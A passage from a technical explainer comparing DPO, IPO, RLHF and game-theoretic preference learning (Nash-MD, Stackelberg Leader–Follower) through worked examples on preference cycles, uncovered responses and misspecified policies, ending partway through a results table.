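Many developers train on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a simpler alternative to RLHF. It trains the language model on the comparisons with a single loss and needs no reinforcement learning. But DPO still gives each response one score, computed from the model's own probabilities, so it gets the same results as RLHF on the cycle and compromise examples.

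### The DPO loss

For a given reward, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, uses only the difference between two responses' rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) cancels in that difference. What remains is the implicit reward

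r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

and the DPO loss on a comparison is the usual log-loss with r̂ in place of r:

−log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)).

If the policy is fully flexible, every reward has a matching policy under this change of variables. The DPO loss of a policy equals the log-loss of its implicit reward, so the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the one RLHF would reach from the best-fitting reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived this equivalence for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that it also holds when no reward fits the preferences exactly, provided the log-loss has a minimum at finite scores. The equivalence requires that both methods use the same pairs and that the pairs cover all the responses.

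In the cycle example, the best implicit reward is therefore constant, and DPO leaves the policy at its reference. Dong and colleagues extend their lower bound on the loss caused by cycles to cover DPO. DPO also matches RLHF in the compromise example, where it produces B 99% of the time with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues found that the KL penalty can fail with only two responses, A and B. If every annotator prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits only if the reward gap is infinite. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect and the optimal policy never produces B, however large β is.

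Small samples often look unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, three randomly drawn annotators will all choose A 51% of the time. If the data contain only one choice per pair, every pair looks unanimous. In a small experiment, Azar and colleagues gave DPO one comparison for each pair of three responses, with a beating b, b beating c, and a beating c. The policy converged to always producing a for every penalty weight they tried. They also point out that, more commonly, when there are many responses and few comparisons, some responses will never win, and DPO pushes their probabilities to zero.

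RLHF has the same optimum as DPO in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. For example, if the learned reward gap is 3 instead of infinite, a policy with β = 10 and an even reference produces A 57% of the time. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can still stop training early.

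### Identity preference optimisation

To keep the penalty effective, Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from a fixed distribution μ, Ψ is a non-decreasing function, and τ is the penalty weight (β in RLHF). Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and an exact reward exists. Then Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) is r(y) − r(y'), and averaging over y' leaves r(y) minus a constant, which is the RLHF objective. The log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1, so a unanimous pair can outweigh any penalty.

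Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, which never exceeds 1. Let s(y) be the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from μ. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/τ). Define

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')).

At the optimum, h(y, y') = (s(y) − s(y'))/τ for every pair. Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides, except that the data contain individual choices rather than values of s. Azar and colleagues prove that developers can replace s(y) − s(y') with 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 otherwise. This works because h is a difference of two terms, one for each response, so only each response's average result affects the minimum. Counting each comparison once in each order gives (h − 1/τ)² + h², where h now stands for h(y⁺, y⁻). Up to a constant, this is twice

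(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²,

which is the IPO loss. DPO keeps widening the gap on a unanimous pair, but IPO has a finite target of 1/(2τ).

Suppose everyone prefers A to B, and both μ and the reference policy are uniform. A ties with itself half the time and beats B the other half, so s(A) = 3/4 and s(B) = 1/4. The optimal policy produces A with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 62% when τ = 1. The table compares A's share under the two methods as the majority preferring A grows.

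| Annotators who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 56% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 67% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

With β = 10, the penalty still constrains DPO when 99.9% of annotators agree, and it fails completely only at 100%. The counterexample therefore matters most for small data sets, where the recorded preferences are often unanimous.

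### What IPO does not fix

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with a different reward, a response's average probability of winning. This is the Borda score, so IPO also gives each response a single number. In the compromise example, if μ is uniform and we count self-comparisons as draws, the scores are 0.533 for A, 0.633 for B and 0.333 for C. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the policy produces B 71% of the time and A 26%, although most annotators prefer A to B.

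By the Borda theorem, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward is an increasing function of the same scores. In the population limit, when both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from μ, the DPO and IPO rewards therefore rank all responses in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with "modeling non-transitive preferences". IPO does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a cycle does not violate its assumptions. But each response in the cycle example has a score of 1/2, so IPO returns the reference policy, as DPO does.

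IPO also depends on which responses developers sample. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this because IPO's optimum is an explicit function of the preferences, μ and the reference policy. In the compromise example, IPO still ranks A above B only if C makes up less than a ninth of μ. With τ = 0.1 and a reference that produces A and B equally often, cutting C's share of μ from a third to 1% raises A's share of the A and B responses from 27% to 61%. The same change causes a larger reversal in DPO with β = 0.1, where A's share rises from 1% to 86%.

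Because its target is finite, IPO can reach zero loss while the rejected response remains the more likely one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the reference policy produces A 30% of the time and B 70%, and everyone prefers A, the target with τ = 1 multiplies the ratio of A to B by e^0.5, or 1.65. The IPO policy then still produces A only 41% of the time. RLHF can also leave the worse response more likely when the reward gap is finite, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes, because its objective explicitly trades reward against closeness to the reference. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much the developer trusts the reference policy.

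### Responses missing from the data

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the comparisons cover every response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, not how far either probability moves from its reference value.

Suppose annotators compare only A and B, and 55% prefer A. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the IPO loss is lowest when the policy produces A about 1.65 times as often as B. A policy that produces A 62% of the time and B 38% therefore has the same loss as one that produces A 6.2% of the time, B 3.8%, and a third response, C, 90%. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum is unique only if the comparisons cover everything the reference policy can produce.

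*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that DPO can reach policies that RLHF cannot. The reference policy produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. If the policy produces A with probability a and B with probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is lowest whenever b is zero, so a policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time is optimal. RLHF can't produce this policy because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, and C's reference probability is zero.

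This proof depends on the reference giving C a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. If the reference produces C 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, RLHF can also end up producing C 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the reward model only has to score C 0.68 above A and B, and comparisons between A and B don't limit C's score. In practice, RLHF has an advantage because it generates responses during training. When the policy starts to produce C, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty counts against it, whereas the DPO loss contains no term for C.

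Xu, Fu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some missing responses high scores, but the KL penalty kept the RLHF policy from producing them often. In the same paper, RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task. These results depend on careful tuning, as the researchers identify several implementation details that PPO needs to perform well.

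The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a theorem by Song and colleagues that explains part of this gap. Methods that learn from a fixed data set, such as DPO and IPO, need data that cover the responses of every policy they might reach, while methods that generate responses during training need data that cover only the best policy's responses. One remedy, hybrid preference optimisation, keeps the DPO loss on the collected comparisons and adds a KL penalty on responses that the model generates during training. In the example where annotators compare only A and B, this penalty would rule out the policy that produces C 90% of the time. Another remedy, iterative DPO, alternates between training and collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses.

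### Preferred responses that become less likely

DPO can also make the preferred response itself less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, consider a reference policy that produces the chosen response 40% of the time and the rejected one 10%. Compare two policies that training might reach, with β = 1:

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
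| Reference | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Policy 2 | 4% | 0.1% | 95.9% | 0.10 |

Policy 2 has the lowest loss, although it produces the chosen response only a tenth as often as the reference does. The loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's, and Policy 2 increases that ratio most by making the rejected response very rare.

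Training may not reach policy 2, even though the loss there is low. If each response had its own adjustable logit (the number the model converts into a probability), a small gradient step on this comparison would always make the chosen response more likely. In a real language model, responses share parameters, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the chosen response less likely.

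For example, suppose a model places the answers "Yes", "No" and "Never" at 1, −1 and −2 on a scale. Each answer's logit is its position times a hidden value, plus a fixed offset for that answer. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the hidden value, because "No" is higher on the scale. This also raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", because "Yes" is higher still. If the model starts with "No" at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, raising the hidden value by 2 gives "Yes" 86% and "No" 13%. The loss still falls, because the ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 17 to 126.

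Razin and colleagues observed this in models they trained with DPO, each on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. The shift is sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved to other spellings of "yes".

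The same effect weakened safety training. The researchers generated pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and trained two models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so DPO was often separating two similar answers. After training, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. In the single-prompt experiments, IPO lowered the probability of preferred answers by similar amounts.

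To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues sum the model's internal vectors along each response. They score each pair by taking the inner product of the two sums and subtracting the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. Higher scores mean more similar responses. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for response length, prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response's probability also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. They also note that DPO has often improved models' general performance, so the shift may usually be harmless outside safety training.

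Cho and colleagues warn that the weight of such an extra term is hard to choose, because a small weight has little effect and a large one dominates training. They instead replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), which can't fall to zero. With λ = 0.5, policy 2's loss rises to 1.80, while policy 1's stays at 0.41. If training starts from the reference and the loss on a single pair never rises, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. But the loss on that pair is still lowest when the policy always produces the chosen response, whatever β is, so this method does not solve Azar and colleagues' problem.

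### Policies that cannot represent the reward

The equivalence with RLHF also assumes a fully flexible policy. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example of how DPO can go wrong without this assumption, even with unlimited data and an exact Bradley–Terry reward. The example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it produces them equally often.

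The implicit rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. The true reward for response 1 is 1 higher than for response 3, which requires βθ = 1. But response 2 is better than response 1, which requires a negative θ. If most of the data compare responses 1 and 3, DPO fits a positive θ and makes response 2, the best response, less likely. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

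| Method and data | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1–3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the exact reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO makes the best response less likely if pair 1–3 is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other pairs. The pair frequencies don't affect RLHF here, because a separate reward model with a free score for each response fits every comparison exactly. RLHF then chooses the best θ for that reward.

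To fix this, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. They allow only numbers that could be added to the reward without affecting RLHF's choice of θ when β is large. In the example, this means adding the same amount to responses 1 and 2. Adding 1.5 to both and setting βθ to −0.5 reproduces every true reward gap, so the pair frequencies no longer matter. The match with RLHF is only approximate when β is small. With β = 1, the policy produces the best response 51% of the time, compared with 66% for RLHF.

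Training Llama-3.1-8B with AuxDPO on a general preference data set raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 25.4% to 39.3%. Training with DPO raised it to 27.1%, and with IPO to 31.7%. The comparison did not include RLHF, so it does not show how much AuxDPO narrows the gap to RLHF.

The three-response example favours RLHF because it restricts the policy but not the reward model. Real reward models are limited too. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that either RLHF or DPO can do better, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is too restricted. When both models are restricted in the same way, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can beat both RLHF and standard DPO. They also construct a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons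 than DPO to learn a good reward.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a separate, explicit reward model is more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar data. The two were about equally good at identifying the preferred response on data like the training set. When the prompts or responses came from other sources, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. The researchers then used each kind of reward to label new comparisons for two rounds of iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The model trained with the explicit reward's labels beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit reward's labels.

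## Training against a preference model as a game

RLHF, DPO and IPO all score each response separately. A preference model instead takes two responses and predicts which one annotators prefer. Munos and colleagues train it with the ordinary log-loss. In the population limit, it learns the exact preference probability for every pair in the data, regardless of how often each pair appears and even when majorities form a cycle. It is less accurate on rare pairs when data is limited, and it cannot learn about comparisons that developers leave out.

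A preference model does not by itself determine what the policy should produce. Munos and colleagues answer that question with a game between two policies. Let P(π ≻ π') be the probability that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy that solves

max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The solution, called a Nash policy, has the best possible win rate against its toughest opponent. It exists because P(π ≻ π') is linear in each policy's probabilities, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies. By that theorem, the win rate when both sides play optimally is the same whichever side chooses first. Both sides can choose any policy and their win rates add up to 1, so this win rate must be 1/2. No other policy therefore beats a Nash policy more than half the time.

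The idea long predates language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the voting theorist Germain Kreweras, who proposed choosing a winner by a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Peter Fishburn later developed the theory of these maximal lotteries. Researchers rediscovered the solution, calling it the "von Neumann winner", in work on dueling bandits, a learning problem in which an algorithm tries two options at a time and observes only which one wins.

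### The Nash policy in the running examples

In the cycle example, the Nash policy produces A, B and C each a third of the time. Against this mixture, every response wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of its comparisons, so no opponent can win more than half the time. RLHF leaves the policy at its reference, which gives the same mixture only if the reference was uniform. If the reference produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always produces C beats the RLHF policy 62% of the time.

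In the compromise example, the Nash policy always produces A, whereas the fitted reward is highest for B. Since A is the Condorcet winner, a policy that always produces it wins at least half its comparisons against any policy, and more than half against any policy that sometimes produces B or C.

Liu and colleagues prove the general rule that, if no two responses tie, a Nash policy that always gives the same response exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and it is then the only Nash policy. Without a Condorcet winner, a Nash policy must mix at least three responses. If it mixed only two, the one that the majority prefers would win more than half its comparisons against the mixture.

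In a cycle of three responses, the Nash policy produces each response in proportion to the majority margin between the other two. In the earlier variant of the cycle, where the group that ranks A ≻ B ≻ C makes up 40% and the other two groups 30% each, the margins are 40 points for A over B, 40 for B over C and 20 for C over A. The Nash policy therefore produces A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, whereas RLHF with β = 0.1 produces C only 5% of the time.

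### Small changes in the population

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy also responds more gradually to changes in the population. In their example, relabelled here to match the cycle, one group of annotators prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. The second and third groups are always equal in size, and neither method has a KL penalty.

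| Size of the group that prefers A to B | Policy with the highest reward | Nash policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 31.3% | always B | 34.3%, 34.3%, 31.3% |
| 33.3% | any policy | 33.3% each |
| 35.3% | always A | 32.3%, 32.3%, 35.3% |

A change of four percentage points in one group switches every response of the reward-trained policy from B to A, but it moves the Nash shares by at most four points.

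The Nash policy is not always this stable. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses that are almost tied. If slightly more than half of annotators prefer the first, RLHF and NLHF both always produce it. If a few annotators change their minds and the majority shifts, both methods switch completely to the second.

A KL penalty removes the jump for both methods. If the reference policy chooses A half the time and support for A rises from 49% to 51%, then with β = 0.1, A's share rises from 40% to 60% under RLHF and from 47.5% to 52.5% under the Nash policy.

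### Different goals even when the reward is exact

Maximising reward and maximising the chance of winning can conflict even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Annotators prefer the second to the first 90% of the time, the third to the first 67% of the time, and the second to the third 82% of the time. If the policy is unrestricted, always giving the second response maximises both objectives.

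Now suppose the policy must produce the first response exactly twice as often as the second. It can then always produce the third response, mix the first two in the ratio 2:1, or do something in between. The mixture has an average reward of (log 9)/3 = 0.73, compared with log 2 = 0.69 for the third response, so the mixture maximises reward. But the third response beats the mixture with probability

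(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99,

or 50.5%, so always producing it is the Nash policy among those allowed.

The two objectives disagree because reward grows without limit while a win probability can't exceed 1. The second response's reward is more than three times the third's, but it beats the first response 90% of the time, compared with 67% for the third. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can act like this restriction. The example shows that the objectives differ, but a win rate of 50.5% gives a developer little reason to prefer one over the other.

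### Adding a KL penalty

In practice, each side of the game pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The objective becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. At the equilibrium, the policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. IPO has the same formula, except that its opponent is a fixed distribution μ. In the game, the opponent is the policy itself, so responses that the policy stops producing no longer affect the scores of the others.

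This matters in the compromise example, where B's high score comes from beating C. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the penalised Nash policy produces A 54% of the time, B 41% and C 5%, whereas IPO with a uniform μ produces B 71% of the time. In the game, C becomes rare, so beating it adds little to B's score. As before, A gets more than B only if C's share is below 1/9, but that share now depends on the policy. If τ is above about 0.18, C's share stays above 1/9 and the policy produces B more often than A. A Condorcet winner is therefore guaranteed to come first only if the penalty is weak enough. With τ = 0.01, the policy produces A 99% of the time.

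### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

A natural way to train the policy is to have it compete against its current version and shift towards whatever wins. But the policy can then cycle instead of converging. In the cycle example, a policy that mostly produces A shifts towards C, which beats A, then towards B, which beats C, and then back towards A, which beats B. For many such algorithms, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing every past version of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

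Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), makes the latest policy converge by pulling the opponent towards the reference. Let η be the step size. Each step has three parts:

1. Form an opponent m by mixing the current policy with the reference: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this opponent, P(y ≻ m).
3. Set the new policy to π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m)).

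The step size shrinks over time, with η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, counting from zero. In the compromise example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the policy changes as follows, with the remaining probability on C.

| Policy | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% |
| After 1 step | 26% | 71% |
| After 2 steps | 36% | 61% |
| After 3 steps | 42% | 55% |
| After 6 steps | 49% | 47% |
| Equilibrium | 54% | 41% |

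The opponent in the first step is the reference policy, so that step produces the IPO policy. As C becomes rarer in later opponents, B loses its advantage, and A overtakes it at the sixth step.

After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps, but in this example six steps are enough.

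A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical version, Nash-MD-PG, learns from samples. For each prompt, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, then uses the preference model to estimate the probability that the policy's response is better. It makes that response more likely if the probability exceeds one half by more than the KL penalty, and less likely otherwise. It samples the opponent's response by mixing the current and reference models' predictions one token at a time. This is not quite the same as mixing their distributions over whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference for later work.

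Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A policy trained mostly against itself, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy, beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained by pure self-play won 48.9%, and one trained only against the fixed reference won 14.8%. The researchers say the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is superior, since RLHF used a separately trained reward model and they did not tune each method. The results are better evidence about the choice of opponent, because the game-based policies shared a preference model and training settings.

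Several related methods also train a policy against its own responses. Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) draws several responses to a prompt and rewards each one by the share of the others it beats. The similarly named SPPO estimates each response's win rate against the current policy and fits the next policy's log-probabilities to a target based on it. Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) turns clear wins and losses among sampled responses into training pairs and learns from them with a loss similar to DPO's. SPPO and DNO repeat these steps in rounds, which avoids some of the instability of ordinary reinforcement learning.

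### Letting one policy respond to the other

In the Nash game, neither side sees the other's response before choosing its own. Pásztor and colleagues let one side move first, which economists call a Stackelberg game. A policy called the Leader produces a response, and a second policy, the Follower, sees it before producing its own. The Leader maximises the chance that annotators prefer its response to the Follower's, and the Follower minimises that chance.

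In the cycle example, the Follower's best reply to A is C, its best reply to B is A, and its best reply to C is B. Whatever the Leader produces, two thirds of annotators prefer the Follower's reply, so the Leader has no reason to favour any response. In the variant with groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, only 60% of annotators prefer C to A, but 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, so the Leader always produces A. Without a KL penalty, the game always has a solution in which neither policy randomises. In the compromise example, the Leader produces A and the Follower can do no better than repeat it.

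Pásztor and colleagues see the Follower as a way to serve individual users. Suppose a user ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and asks for new responses until A appears. With the uniform Nash policy, the chance of seeing A is 56% after two responses and 70% after three. If a uniform Leader produces the first response and the Follower produces the rest, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because the Follower goes round the cycle. Sampling from the Nash policy without replacement would do equally well, so the advantage in this example comes from avoiding repetition.

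They tested the method on HelpSteer2, a data set of conversations that people rated on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. All the policies started from the version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. For RLHF, they used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. The table shows how often the row's policy beat the column's.

| | Base model | RLOO | Nash-MD-PG | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
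| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The Leader and Nash-MD-PG performed about equally well, and both beat the reward-trained policy roughly 61% of the time. The Follower did best, but it generates its answer after seeing the Leader's, so each answer takes two generations. A preference model fitted to HelpSteer2 judged all these comparisons. That model may score policies higher if they were trained against a preference model, and the results do not show which answers people would choose.

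Training to improve a given response seemed to matter. When Pásztor and colleagues asked the untrained base model to improve RLOO's responses, the judge preferred its revisions 44.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the trained Follower's revisions.

In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Follower won 44.6% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. The Leader won 35.0%, and a DPO version of the same model won 33.4%. But on a test of following precise instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, below the Leader (71.7%) and the DPO model (75.2%).

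### Choosing the payoff

The payoff in a policy game can be a function of the preference probability instead of the probability itself. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study payoffs of the form Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ can be any function, and ask which choices of Ψ give sensible results without a KL penalty.

Their first requirement is Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, the policy must always produce it. A payoff meets this requirement if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

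- Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) when t is above one half;
- Ψ(t) is less than Ψ(1/2) when t is below one half.

Only the direction of a majority therefore matters, not its size. Shi and colleagues conclude that a preference model can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right response, provided it predicts the direction of every majority correctly and treats a response as tied with itself. In the compromise example, a model that puts A's support against C at 90% instead of 55% does no harm. But if it puts A's support against B at 49% instead of 55%, B appears to be the Condorcet winner and the policy always produces it.

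When there is no Condorcet winner, a natural extension is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. A game is Smith consistent if its policy produces only responses from this set. For functions that are continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this requires one more condition:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

One side's gain must therefore equal the other's loss, measured from a tie. The preference probability satisfies this condition, and so do the log-odds.

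Adding a response to the cycle example shows what can go wrong when the extra condition fails. Suppose 49% of each group rank a new response D first and 51% rank it last. Majorities prefer A, B and C to D, so the Smith set is {A, B, C}, and the Nash policy never produces D. But suppose the payoff is log P(y ≻ y'), which satisfies the Condorcet conditions but not the extra one. Against a uniform mixture of A, B and C, each of those three has an average payoff of −0.73, while D has −0.71. The logarithm gives so much weight to the heavy defeats within the cycle that the policy always produces D. The Leader in the Stackelberg game also chooses D when there is no KL penalty, because D's lowest win rate against any response is 49%, compared with 33% for each of the others.

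The log-odds result also helps explain why RLHF fails in the compromise example. If the two policies play a game with log-odds as the payoff, A wins. If the opponent is a fixed, uniform mixture of the three responses, B has the highest average log-odds because of its 95% majority over C. So the game restores the Condorcet winner because the opponent can adapt, not because of the choice between probabilities and log-odds.

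Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not satisfy the extra condition. Such a model might predict a 60% chance that A beats B when A comes first, but a 45% chance that B beats A when the order is reversed. A policy trained against such a model can produce responses outside the Smith set.

They also prove a negative result about preference matching, which aims to preserve diversity by making the policy reproduce a target distribution that reflects the population. For example, if 55% of annotators prefer A to B, the policy should produce A 55% of the time. Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact, no smooth payoff that developers could learn from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target. This limit applies to methods that change only the payoff. With two responses, ordinary RLHF matches the 55–45 split if β is 1 and the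 reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

### Counterexamples to the game

The Nash policy follows the majority's preference, however small the majority is and however strongly the minority objects. In the compromise example, it always produces A, even if B has the higher average value. The Pell Grant chatbot would never mention the grant, since most of its users prefer not to see the information. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries nevertheless have the best worst-case guarantee on average value among methods that use only anonymous pairwise comparisons.

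Liu and colleagues present mixing responses as a way to preserve minority preferences. The policy mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and this makes its answers random. In the cycle example, a user who asks three times whether it is safe to run every day might get a plain yes, a balanced paragraph and a list of warnings. Pásztor and colleagues object to this randomness where users need consistent answers. The Nash guarantee also applies only before the policy draws a response. Once it has drawn one, two thirds of annotators would prefer a particular alternative to it.

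A response can lose probability when annotators rank it higher. Suppose that of 100 annotators, 30 hold each of the three rankings in the cycle and the other 10 rank A ≻ C ≻ B. The Nash policy produces A 25% of the time, B 25% and C 50%. If those 10 annotators move B above C, B's share falls to 20%. B now beats C by a larger margin, but this increases A's share instead of B's. Kim and colleagues list this failure of monotonicity as a known defect of maximal lotteries.

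Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response does not affect a maximal lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original. For example, suppose 501 of 1,000 annotators prefer A to C, the only other response. The Nash policy always produces A. Now add A′, a rewording of A that 900 annotators like slightly better. Two annotators who ranked A above C rank A′ below C, so 501 prefer C to A′. The Nash policy now produces C about 99.5% of the time.

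The three responses now form a cycle in which A′ beats A, A beats C and C beats A′. The margin between A′ and A is 800 votes, and the other two margins are 2 votes each, so C's share is 800/804, or 99.5%. Adding a slightly better way of saying yes makes the policy give the warnings almost every time. A reward fitted to data in which every pair is equally frequent would rank A′ first. The example needs a near-tie between A and C. A KL penalty weakens the effect, and C's share falls to 43% with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

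Kim and colleagues mainly object that neither RLHF nor the Nash policy reflects the sizes of groups. They group annotators by favourite response and require each favourite's probability to be at least α times its group's share of annotators, for some positive fraction α. In the compromise example, B is the favourite of 45% of annotators but the Nash policy never produces it, so no positive α meets this requirement. The requirement also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, under which a Condorcet winner must get all the probability.

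Pairwise comparisons do not reveal exactly how many annotators have each response as their favourite, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is y prefers it to every other response, so the group can't be larger than

u(y) = min over y' of P(y ≻ y').

Kim and colleagues propose making each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the compromise example, the limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C, so the policy produces them 52%, 43% and 5% of the time. In the cycle example, the method gives the same uniform mixture as the Nash policy. Adjusting a parameter gradually shifts the method from proportional shares to always choosing the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

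The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The next table gives each policy's win rate against a film chosen uniformly at random, and the largest α that the policy satisfied.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash | 77.1% | 0 |
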